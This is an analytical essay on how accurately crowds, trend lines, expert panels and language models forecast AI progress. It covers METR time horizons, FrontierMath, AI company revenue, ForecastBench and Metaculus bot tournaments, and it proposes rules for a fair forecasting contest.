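OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $1.3 billion in October 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024. Growth at the same rate for another 16 months would have brought it to about $18 billion, more than the crowd forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined. Anthropic's revenue was $0.1 billion in September 2023, and reports projected $1 billion for the end of 2024. Growth at that rate for another year gives about $6 billion. Adding xAI's $0.1 billion brings the total to about $25 billion, which was roughly $6 billion too low, while the crowd's forecast was $14 billion too low.

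This trend depends heavily on the dates chosen. Extrapolating only from OpenAI's growth between June and August 2024 would have given less than $6 billion for the company at the end of 2025.

Respondents' explanations suggest that many expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling from the correct starting value of $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

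On FrontierMath, an extrapolation did worse than the crowd. Epoch AI's analyst wrote in May 2025 that the best score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and later thought 75% had been a reasonable forecast. The analyst relied partly on simulations based on the few scores then available and the number of problems at each difficulty level, and now believes the sudden jump from o3 had too much influence. The MATH trend in 2022 depended just as heavily on Minerva.

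### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started a three-year panel in 2025 that surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public (*Introducing LEAP*). The surveys are monthly, and the experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

The table combines the institute's results with figures from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and reviewed a range of AI forecasts in October 2026.

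| Measure | Date forecast | Forecast | Actual value so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | End of 2026 | Todd 32%, most panelists lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | End of 2026 | Experts 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% METR time horizon | End of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
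| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | End of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath row is hard to reconcile with the AI Digest survey. In the winter of 2024–2025, the AI Digest crowd expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. Most panelists forecast less than 32% for a date a year later, even though o3's results had been public for months when they answered. A crowd's makeup can therefore matter more than how recent its information is. AI Digest's respondents had chosen to follow a newsletter about AI progress, and most expected that progress to be fast.

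LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The survey closed on December 20, 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%, which the experts had not expected for five years. A reader commenting on the results pointed out that the best models had each solved only one of the 15 problems in the set, or 7%. The experts' forecast for 2026 was still better than a no-change forecast of 7%. The 2026 outcome will be at least 33%, so the experts foresaw at most 28% of the rise from 7%. If the outcome is 53%, they foresaw 16%.

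The same reader warned against concluding too much from the jump. Four models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2's five problems added only two to what AI could already do. With 15 problems, the score of a model that solves a third of them on average has a standard error of 12 percentage points, so the best score among many models probably overstates that model's ability. But panelists were forecasting the best score, so they should have allowed for this.

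Experts and superforecasters usually gave similar forecasts, and where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. Individual forecasters disagreed much more than the two groups did. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030.

### A worked example: the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026

When the panel's spring 2026 survey opened on April 20, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The end of the year was 255 days away, or 8.4 months. Two doubling times give very different forecasts:

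- seven months, the long-run estimate: 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours
- 4.3 months, the estimate since 2023: 1.5 × 2^(8.4/4.3) = 5.8 hours

The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, the same as the slower trend, and the superforecasters' was 3.5 hours. The public's median of 3 hours implies a doubling time of 8.4 months.

The numerical match with the older trend does not show how panelists reached their answers. Some may have used the faster recent trend and expected growth to slow. The experts' median forecast was 1.18 doublings, 61% of the 1.95 that the faster trend implies, so it also looks like ordinary trend damping. Others may have expected METR to have trouble measuring stronger models.

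The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was 1.05 doublings above the starting value. For the experts' forecast to be exactly right, the record would have to rise by only 10% over the rest of the year.

Mythos Preview was still the latest model on METR's chart in August. In October, Todd judged that a forecast of 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, was on track.

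The November update by Kinniment and colleagues provides more recent evidence. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a week, and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, the 80% time horizon is probably between 4 and 8 hours. The lower figure assumes a ratio of about 10 between the two horizons, as for Claude Opus 4.6, and the higher one assumes a ratio of 5, the minimum for Mythos Preview. Both are above all three medians, but the update includes longer tasks, so they are not strictly comparable with the figure panelists started from.

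The gap between 3.1 and 3.4 hours is also small compared with the uncertainty in the measurement. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises time horizons by 28 to 47%. That would put Mythos Preview at 4.0 to 4.6 hours, more than any of the groups forecast for December.

### Forecasts of the 50% time horizon

#### A market and a poll of METR's staff

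A question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, asked for the longest 50% time horizon of any model released by the end of August 2026. *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) gives the odds at a time when GPT-5 held the record with 2 hours and 17 minutes:

| Longest 50% time horizon | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 hours | 18% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 12% |
| 8 to 12 hours | 22% |
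| 12 to 16 hours | 17% |
| 16 to 24 hours | 19% |
| 24 hours or more | 11% |

The traders' median forecast was about 11.5 hours. METR later estimated a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023 on the tasks it was using then, and extending that trend to the end of August gives 11.7 hours, almost the same as the traders' median. METR then measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, an outcome traders had given a 30% chance.

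Much of this miss may come from METR's switch to new tasks, which raised GPT-5's measured time horizon by 55%. If the new tasks raised Mythos Preview's horizon by the same proportion, its 16 hours would be about 10 hours on the old scale. That is within the range traders thought most likely, although METR's 16-hour figure is only a lower limit.

In an informal poll of METR's staff, quoted by a trader on the same page, 12 respondents gave an average probability of 68% that the record would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. These answers imply a median of roughly 22 hours. If the November figure of about a week is a 50% time horizon, the record has passed both thresholds, so even the staff of the organization that makes the measurements underestimated how fast it would rise.

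#### One forecaster's median

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and now works at METR, came third among the AI Digest respondents. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra explains a forecast made on January 14, 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. The long-run trend, a little under two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

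Cotra started from a formula and adjusted it for information the formula lacked, in the right direction but by too little. Two weeks after the forecast, METR published a faster estimate, a doubling every 131 days. From the same starting point, that rate gives about 42 hours, slightly above Cotra's 80th percentile.

In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra did not rely on the 12-hour figure. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. By early March, Cotra thought the 24-hour forecast was much too low and guessed that models would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

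The reported November figure of about 40 hours lies between the two forecasts. The second forecast may still prove right, but going from 40 hours to 100 would take 1.3 more doublings, or almost five months at one doubling every 3.6 months. Forecasters who adjust too little before a surprise can therefore adjust too much afterward, as the AI Digest respondents did on FrontierMath after o3.

Cotra also argued that a task's length may be a poor measure of its difficulty. A project that takes one person a month usually consists of smaller pieces that several people could do at once. If AI agents learn to divide projects this way, their time horizons could suddenly grow much faster, and forecasters could not predict this from past trends.

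### AI 2027, a forecast that was too fast

The AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario describes AI progress month by month until machines surpass humans at nearly everything. A small team wrote it, not a crowd, but it contains many numerical predictions. Two members of the team graded the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

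They calculated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65 in February 2026 and rose to about 0.75 in a preliminary July update. Todd, citing the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives 0.7 to 0.9.

If growth was steady, a pace of 0.75 means the scenario predicted 1/0.75 = 1.33 times the change that happened, so its error is a third of a no-change forecast's. At a pace of 0.65, its error is a little over half of the no-change forecast's.

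The overall figure combines quite different results:

- SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The scenario had it rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario. However, the team had originally published a graph with an error in it, and compared with that curve, the pace was 0.66.

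The result also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own work, averaged by category and got 0.58 to 0.66. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but they consider this a worse measure.

Todd notes that *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Todd also points out that the scenario described the outcome its authors thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast. Possible delays push the median later, so such a scenario will usually look too fast even if its authors' probabilities are good.

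Other comparisons give opposite results. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before is several months ahead of the scenario. By the internal figures that Naam uses, however, the scenario's task lengths at 80% success were 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. The scenario was therefore somewhat too fast on benchmarks, too slow on revenue, and far too fast on the length of real research tasks.

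### Who underestimated progress, and why

Todd's review compares several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months.

The review is one writer's assessment, not a scored comparison. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, though the review includes Todd's own failures. Three of Todd's formal forecasts for the panel were within the stated range, and the other two were much too low. Of the rough figures for the end of 2026 in Todd's March 2025 article, about three were on track and three or four were too low.

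Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is reasonable, because if both trends are equally likely, the average of their forecasts has the lowest expected squared error. But if the faster trend continues, the forecasts will be too low for every measure that depends on it.

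The second reason is the choice of scale. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points would expect the same gain to raise a score of 10% to about 12%. On the logit scale, the rise from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71, which would raise a score of 10% to 19%. The experts were similarly cautious about LiveCodeBench Pro. They expected the best score to double in a year, from 7% to 14%, and then to take four more years to reach 33%, a little over one further doubling.

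By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected both mistakes and reports that later forecasts were more accurate. One of them, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2026, may even have been too high.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, but a no-change forecast would have done just as well.

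## Combining crowds, trend lines and language models

Averaging a crowd forecast with a trend line is often more accurate than using either alone, because they make different mistakes. A trend line doesn't account for news, while crowd forecasts are noisy and underestimate steep growth.

### How much weight each forecast should get

Suppose neither forecast is biased. The trend's errors have standard deviation σ₁, the crowd's have σ₂, and the two have correlation ρ. If the trend gets weight w and the crowd gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

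w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, derived the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The table applies the formula to a trend with a typical error of 10 and a crowd with a typical error of 12.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the trend | Error with the best weight | Error with equal weights |
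|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 9.9 | 10.7 |

When the correlation between the crowd's errors and the trend's is 0.6 or less, equal weights do almost as well as the best ones, and both beat the trend alone. At 0.9, equal weights do worse than the trend alone. The crowd's best weight is then negative, so the formula uses the crowd only to correct for errors that it shares with the trend.

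In practice nobody knows σ₁, σ₂ and ρ, and estimating the weight from n past outcomes adds about V/n to the expected squared error, where V is the error variance with the best weight. With a correlation of 0.3, V is 76, and using equal weights instead of the best ones adds only 2.8. Estimated weights can therefore be expected to beat a simple average only with at least 27 independent past outcomes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* covered 11 frontier models, so for AI series equal weights are safer unless one method is clearly worse.

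The best-known case for equal weights is Blattberg and Hoch (1990), *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, which compared statistical models with managers' forecasts in five business settings. In every setting, combining the two did better than using either alone. On average, the combination's R², the share of variation explained, was 0.09 higher than that of the better single method. They proposed giving the model and the manager half the weight each. Managers knew about things the models left out, and the models applied the same rule every time.

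However, R² measures how closely forecasts and outcomes move together, so forecasts that are always 20% too low can still have a perfect R². Forecasts of AI progress often have this problem. When two forecasts miss in the same direction, their average is worse than the better one. On the AI Digest question about company revenue, the trend was about $6 billion too low and the crowd $14 billion too low, so their average would have missed by $10 billion. On the MATH benchmark, the errors were in opposite directions. The straight line capped at 100% was 5.2 points too high for 2024, and the experts' forecast of 80% was 14.8 points too low. Their average, 90%, would have missed by 4.8 points, only slightly less than the trend.

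### Pooling people and models on COVID-19

*Chimeric forecasting* tested such a combination on COVID-19 in the United States. Every month from January to June 2021, McAndrew and colleagues asked people on two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, to predict national cases and deaths in a single week two or three weeks ahead. They combined forecasts from 68 people on Metaculus and 323 on Good Judgment Open with forecasts from 46 computational models by averaging their quantiles.

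Individual people were less accurate on average than individual models, but the combined human forecast was about as good as the combined model forecast. Adding human forecasts to the model forecasts improved predictions of cases, but made predictions of deaths slightly worse or left them unchanged. McAndrew and colleagues recommend asking crowds to forecast cases and feeding their forecasts into a model of deaths.

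The gain for cases is uncertain. The best of about ten ways of filling in missing forecasts gave a weighted interval score 6,111 lower than the models alone, with a p-value of 0.043. That p-value is consistent with a one-sided test on six surveys, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. With equal weights and missing forecasts left unfilled, the improvement was 2,760 and the p-value 0.14.

The gain was modest partly because people and models made similar mistakes. In all six surveys, the median human and median model forecasts of cases were either both too high or both too low. The human forecasts were closer more often, so adding them helped, but averaging could not cancel errors in the same direction. Weights based on past accuracy gave mixed results, as expected with at most five earlier surveys to base them on.

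Missing forecasts were a practical obstacle, because a crowd can contribute to a regular forecast only if people keep answering. By the models' weekly deadline, the average human forecaster had left 71% of the questions unanswered, compared with 34% for the average model. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, most of the gain came from pooling more people, and models helped most when few people answered.

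### Trend lines for the rates, a crowd for the odds

People find it hard to compound growth in their heads, and a fitted trend cannot reflect news. A forecaster can avoid both problems by using trend lines to supply the possible growth rates and asking the crowd only how likely each one is.

METR's estimates of how fast its time horizon doubles provide two candidates, 7 months over the long run and 4.3 months since 2023. Over a year, the first gives 12/7 = 1.71 doublings, or growth by a factor of 3.3. The second gives 12/4.3 = 2.79 doublings, or a factor of 6.9. If the crowd puts the odds at 40 to 60 in favor of the faster rate, the average is

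0.4 × 1.71 + 0.6 × 2.79 = 2.36 doublings

which is growth by a factor of 5.1.

The crowd can still hold the forecast down by giving the faster trend too little weight. Giving the two trends equal probability would have put the 80% time horizon at 4.5 hours for the end of 2026, above the 3.4 hours that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's experts forecast.

A forecast between two trends will be wrong if either trend holds exactly. If the slower one holds, 5.1 is more than 50% too high. If the faster one holds, 5.1 is 26% too low, and every other forecast based on the same odds will also be too low, as Todd found after forecasting between the old trend and the new one.

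Whether the midpoint is a good choice depends on the scoring rule. It has the lowest expected squared error in doublings, but the faster trend alone has a lower expected absolute error (0.43 doublings against 0.52) because it is right 60% of the time.

### Stating the whole mixture

A forecaster who can give a distribution doesn't have to pick a single number. Suppose the measured time horizon scatters around whichever trend holds with a standard deviation of half a doubling, roughly METR's measurement error for one model. The table compares two forecasts for one year ahead. The first is a bell curve around the midpoint with that standard deviation, and the second is a 40–60 mixture of bell curves around the two trends.

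| | Curve around the midpoint | Mixture of both trends |
|---|---|---|
| 80% range for growth | 3.3 to 8.0 times | 2.6 to 9.7 times |
| Chance that the outcome falls in that range | 58% | 80% |
| Stated chance of growth above 8 times | 10% | 20% |

The midpoint forecast is overconfident because it leaves out the uncertainty about which trend will hold. This matters more at longer horizons. Over two years, the trends give growth by factors of 11 and 48, and the midpoint, 26, is far from both.

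The mixture is also easy to update. If a measurement six months later falls exactly on the faster trend, the probability of that trend should rise from 60% to about 73%. If the measurement came after a full year instead, the probability would rise from 60% to about 94%.

The mixture's forecast depends on which growth rates it includes. METR's November 2026 update reportedly shows task lengths doubling every 3.6 months, which would mean tenfold growth in a year, just above the mixture's 80% range. Giving that rate a fifth of the probability, and keeping the other two rates in a 40 to 60 ratio, raises the central forecast from 5.1-fold to 5.9-fold growth. A careful forecaster would also leave some probability for growth slower than the long-run trend. People can help by proposing rates that don't appear in any past window.

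### Language models as forecasters

Large language models are a third source of forecasts. They can read the news as human forecasters do and run calculations as statistical models do, and they answer every question on time.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing benchmark, publishes 1,000 questions every two weeks. Half are single questions, and half are pairs that ask for the probability of each combination of outcomes. Software generates some of the single questions, called dataset questions, from real time series, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Each dataset question asks for forecasts at eight horizons from 7 days to 10 years. The other single questions, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. All the questions are about the future when forecasters answer them, so a model cannot have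 seen the outcomes in its training data.

In 2024, the institute gave 200 of the single questions to people. *ForecastBench* reports that 500 members of the public answered 20 each, an average of 49 answers per question. The 39 superforecasters had nine days, could discuss the questions, and averaged eight answers per question. The table shows Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, using each group's median forecast.

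| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Best language model, given the market's probability | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Best language model without it | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Eight superforecasters were clearly more accurate than 49 members of the public, another case where skill mattered more than crowd size. The model in both rows is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was more accurate than the public on dataset questions but less accurate on market questions.

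The scores pool horizons of 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, so they do not show whether people's lead grows or shrinks with the horizon. The table also has no time-series model. Always answering 50% is a weak baseline for dataset questions. If protests in Niger rose by 10% in 25% of past months, always answering 25% would score about 0.19, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. A random walk that used the size of past changes could do better.

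Language models then improved quickly. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best had lower Brier scores than the site's crowd but were significantly worse than superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported the same ranking on ForecastBench, with superforecasters modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5.

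By July 2026 the gap between models and superforecasters had probably closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Tests comparing superforecasters' accuracy with that of this system and the leading entries from xAI and Google DeepMind gave p-values of 0.14 to 0.41, which is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it.

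The main weakness is that the superforecasters last answered in 2024. The institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and that estimate becomes less reliable each year. The institute planned a new round for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises further objections, though the company has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really questions about data. Good Judgment also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices, which suggests that the model copied them.

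A language model's forecast adds nothing to the market price if it only copies that price. It adds information if the best combination of the two gives the model's forecast a weight above zero. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) studied 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading models added close to nothing to a liquid market's price, and that this did not improve with newer models. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but that result comes from the only round with published human forecasts. A model can therefore match superforecasters' accuracy without adding anything to a good market's price. There is rarely such a market for METR's next measurement, so a model may be more useful there.

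### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by running people and AI systems on the same questions in the same season. In its FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professionals with strong records on the site plays against the ten best bots, which earn their places on separate questions. Each team's forecast is an aggregate of its members' forecasts, and on yes-or-no questions the score is

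100 × ln(bots' probability of the actual outcome / professionals' probability of it)

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for six seasons.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
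| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals were ahead in every season, but their lead in the summer of 2026 could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of them still beat every individual bot. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the spring the bots did slightly better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though the samples were small.

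Large teams of bots did worse than small ones. In the summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.08. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but adding more bots lowered the score. Weak bots pull the median away from the strong ones, and the strong ones probably have correlated errors. The ten highest-placed bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4.

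### Whether language models share the crowd's errors about AI

Language models that match people on general questions may still forecast AI progress poorly. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September. One event proves little, since events with a 5% chance do happen, and Alexander adds that some experts do not think there is a problem to explain. But the miss is in the same direction as the errors in most human forecasts of AI capability.

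Language models probably share some errors with human forecasters, because they learn from text that people wrote and their searches return human forecasts. Some also have instructions that favor the status quo. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the advice that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most political questions, but on a series that doubles every few months it produces the same damping seen in human forecasts. None of Metaculus's own bots were in the top ten in the spring, so the best systems may not have this bias.

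If two forecasts have errors of the same size with a correlation of 0.9, averaging them reduces the error by only 2.5%. Adding a language model's forecast to that of a crowd that expects slow progress may therefore change very little.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that language models are fast enough to base nearly every step of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis, where people take shortcuts. A model could fit ten trend windows to every AI benchmark in minutes and list what would have to change for each trend to fail. De Neufville also says that models are sometimes too confident and sometimes misapply probability, so someone should check the results.

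Language models' ability to judge the odds is less certain. The odds of a fast trend depend on conditions such as whether companies keep increasing their computing budgets. Alexander reports a Forecasting Research Institute finding from about a year earlier that AI systems were much worse at conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but still rated the models below top superforecasters.

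Trend lines have the advantage of not depending on what sounds plausible. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) credits the best forecasters of AI capabilities with taking straight lines on log-scale charts seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. The same people did worse on politics and culture, where such lines either don't exist or give the wrong answer. Even for AI capabilities, forecasters have to choose which trend line to use.

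### A fair test for AI

None of the contests described so far compares a crowd, a trend line and a language model on the same AI series at several horizons. Such a comparison would need some rules set in advance.

The organizers should publish the baselines, including the code, the scale and the window of past data, before anyone forecasts. Otherwise someone can pick the window that happened to work. For each series, a reasonable set would be:

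- no change from the current record
- the long-run trend
- the trend over the past two years
- the recent trend with its growth halved
- an equal mixture of the two trends

The crowd would then forecast each series directly and also give odds on the trends. Comparing a mixture of the trends weighted by the crowd's odds with an equally weighted mixture would show whether the crowd's judgment about trends improves the forecast.

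Every method should use the same information date. The organizers could save a copy of the data at a fixed hour, run the baselines on it, and give people and language models the next 48 hours to answer. The window should be short because a single release can change the answer, as o3 did in the middle of the AI Digest survey. If a major model comes out during the window, the organizers should rerun the baselines at the close with the new figure included. Language models have to forecast live, as they do on ForecastBench.

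Testing forecasts at horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months would show where each method starts to outperform the others. The table gives the growth in METR's time horizon under the two trends and the number of non-overlapping outcomes in a two-year test.

| Horizon | Growth, 7-month doubling | Growth, 4.3-month doubling | Gap in doublings | Outcomes in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.10 times | 1.17 times | 0.09 | 24 |
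| 3 months | 1.35 times | 1.62 times | 0.27 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.81 times | 2.63 times | 0.54 | 4 |
| 12 months | 3.28 times | 6.92 times | 1.08 | 2 |

One month ahead, the two trends differ by less than a fifth of the measurement error for a single model, so choosing the right one barely improves the forecast. Twelve months ahead the choice matters a lot, but a two-year test has only two separate outcomes. Making a twelve-month forecast every month would give more data points, but consecutive forecasts would share eleven of their twelve months.

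The organizers should calculate the weighted interval score after transforming the data, using logarithms for time horizons and revenue and logits for percentages. The Epoch Capabilities Index needs no transformation. On the logit scale, forecasting 90% when the outcome is 95% is an error of 0.75, while forecasting 50% when the outcome is 55% is an error of 0.20. The larger penalty makes sense because the first forecast implies a 10% error rate, twice the actual 5%. A score of 100% has an infinite logit, so the rules need a ceiling, such as 99%.

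The rules also need to cover changes to the tests. If METR changes its tasks, for example, the organizers should score each forecast against the version in use when it was made, or against a result corrected using models measured on both versions. When an outcome is only a lower limit, such as "at least 16 hours", they could score the probability each forecaster gave to exceeding that limit.

Finally, benchmarks tend to rise together, because a single strong model can set records on all of them on the same day. If the score gaps between two methods have a correlation of 0.6 across benchmarks, five benchmarks give about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and twenty give about as much as 1.6. Adding forecast dates helps far more than adding benchmarks, and so does adding series with other causes, such as the computing power of new chips. The organizers should average the scores within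 each date and test the differences across dates.

Even then, only large differences would show up quickly. Suppose the crowd's score is 20% better than the trend's on average, and this lead varies between dates with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The organizers would need about 18 independent dates for an 80% chance of detecting this lead at the 5% level, and about 71 if the lead were 10%. Collecting 18 dates would take a year and a half at a one-month horizon and nine years at a six-month horizon.
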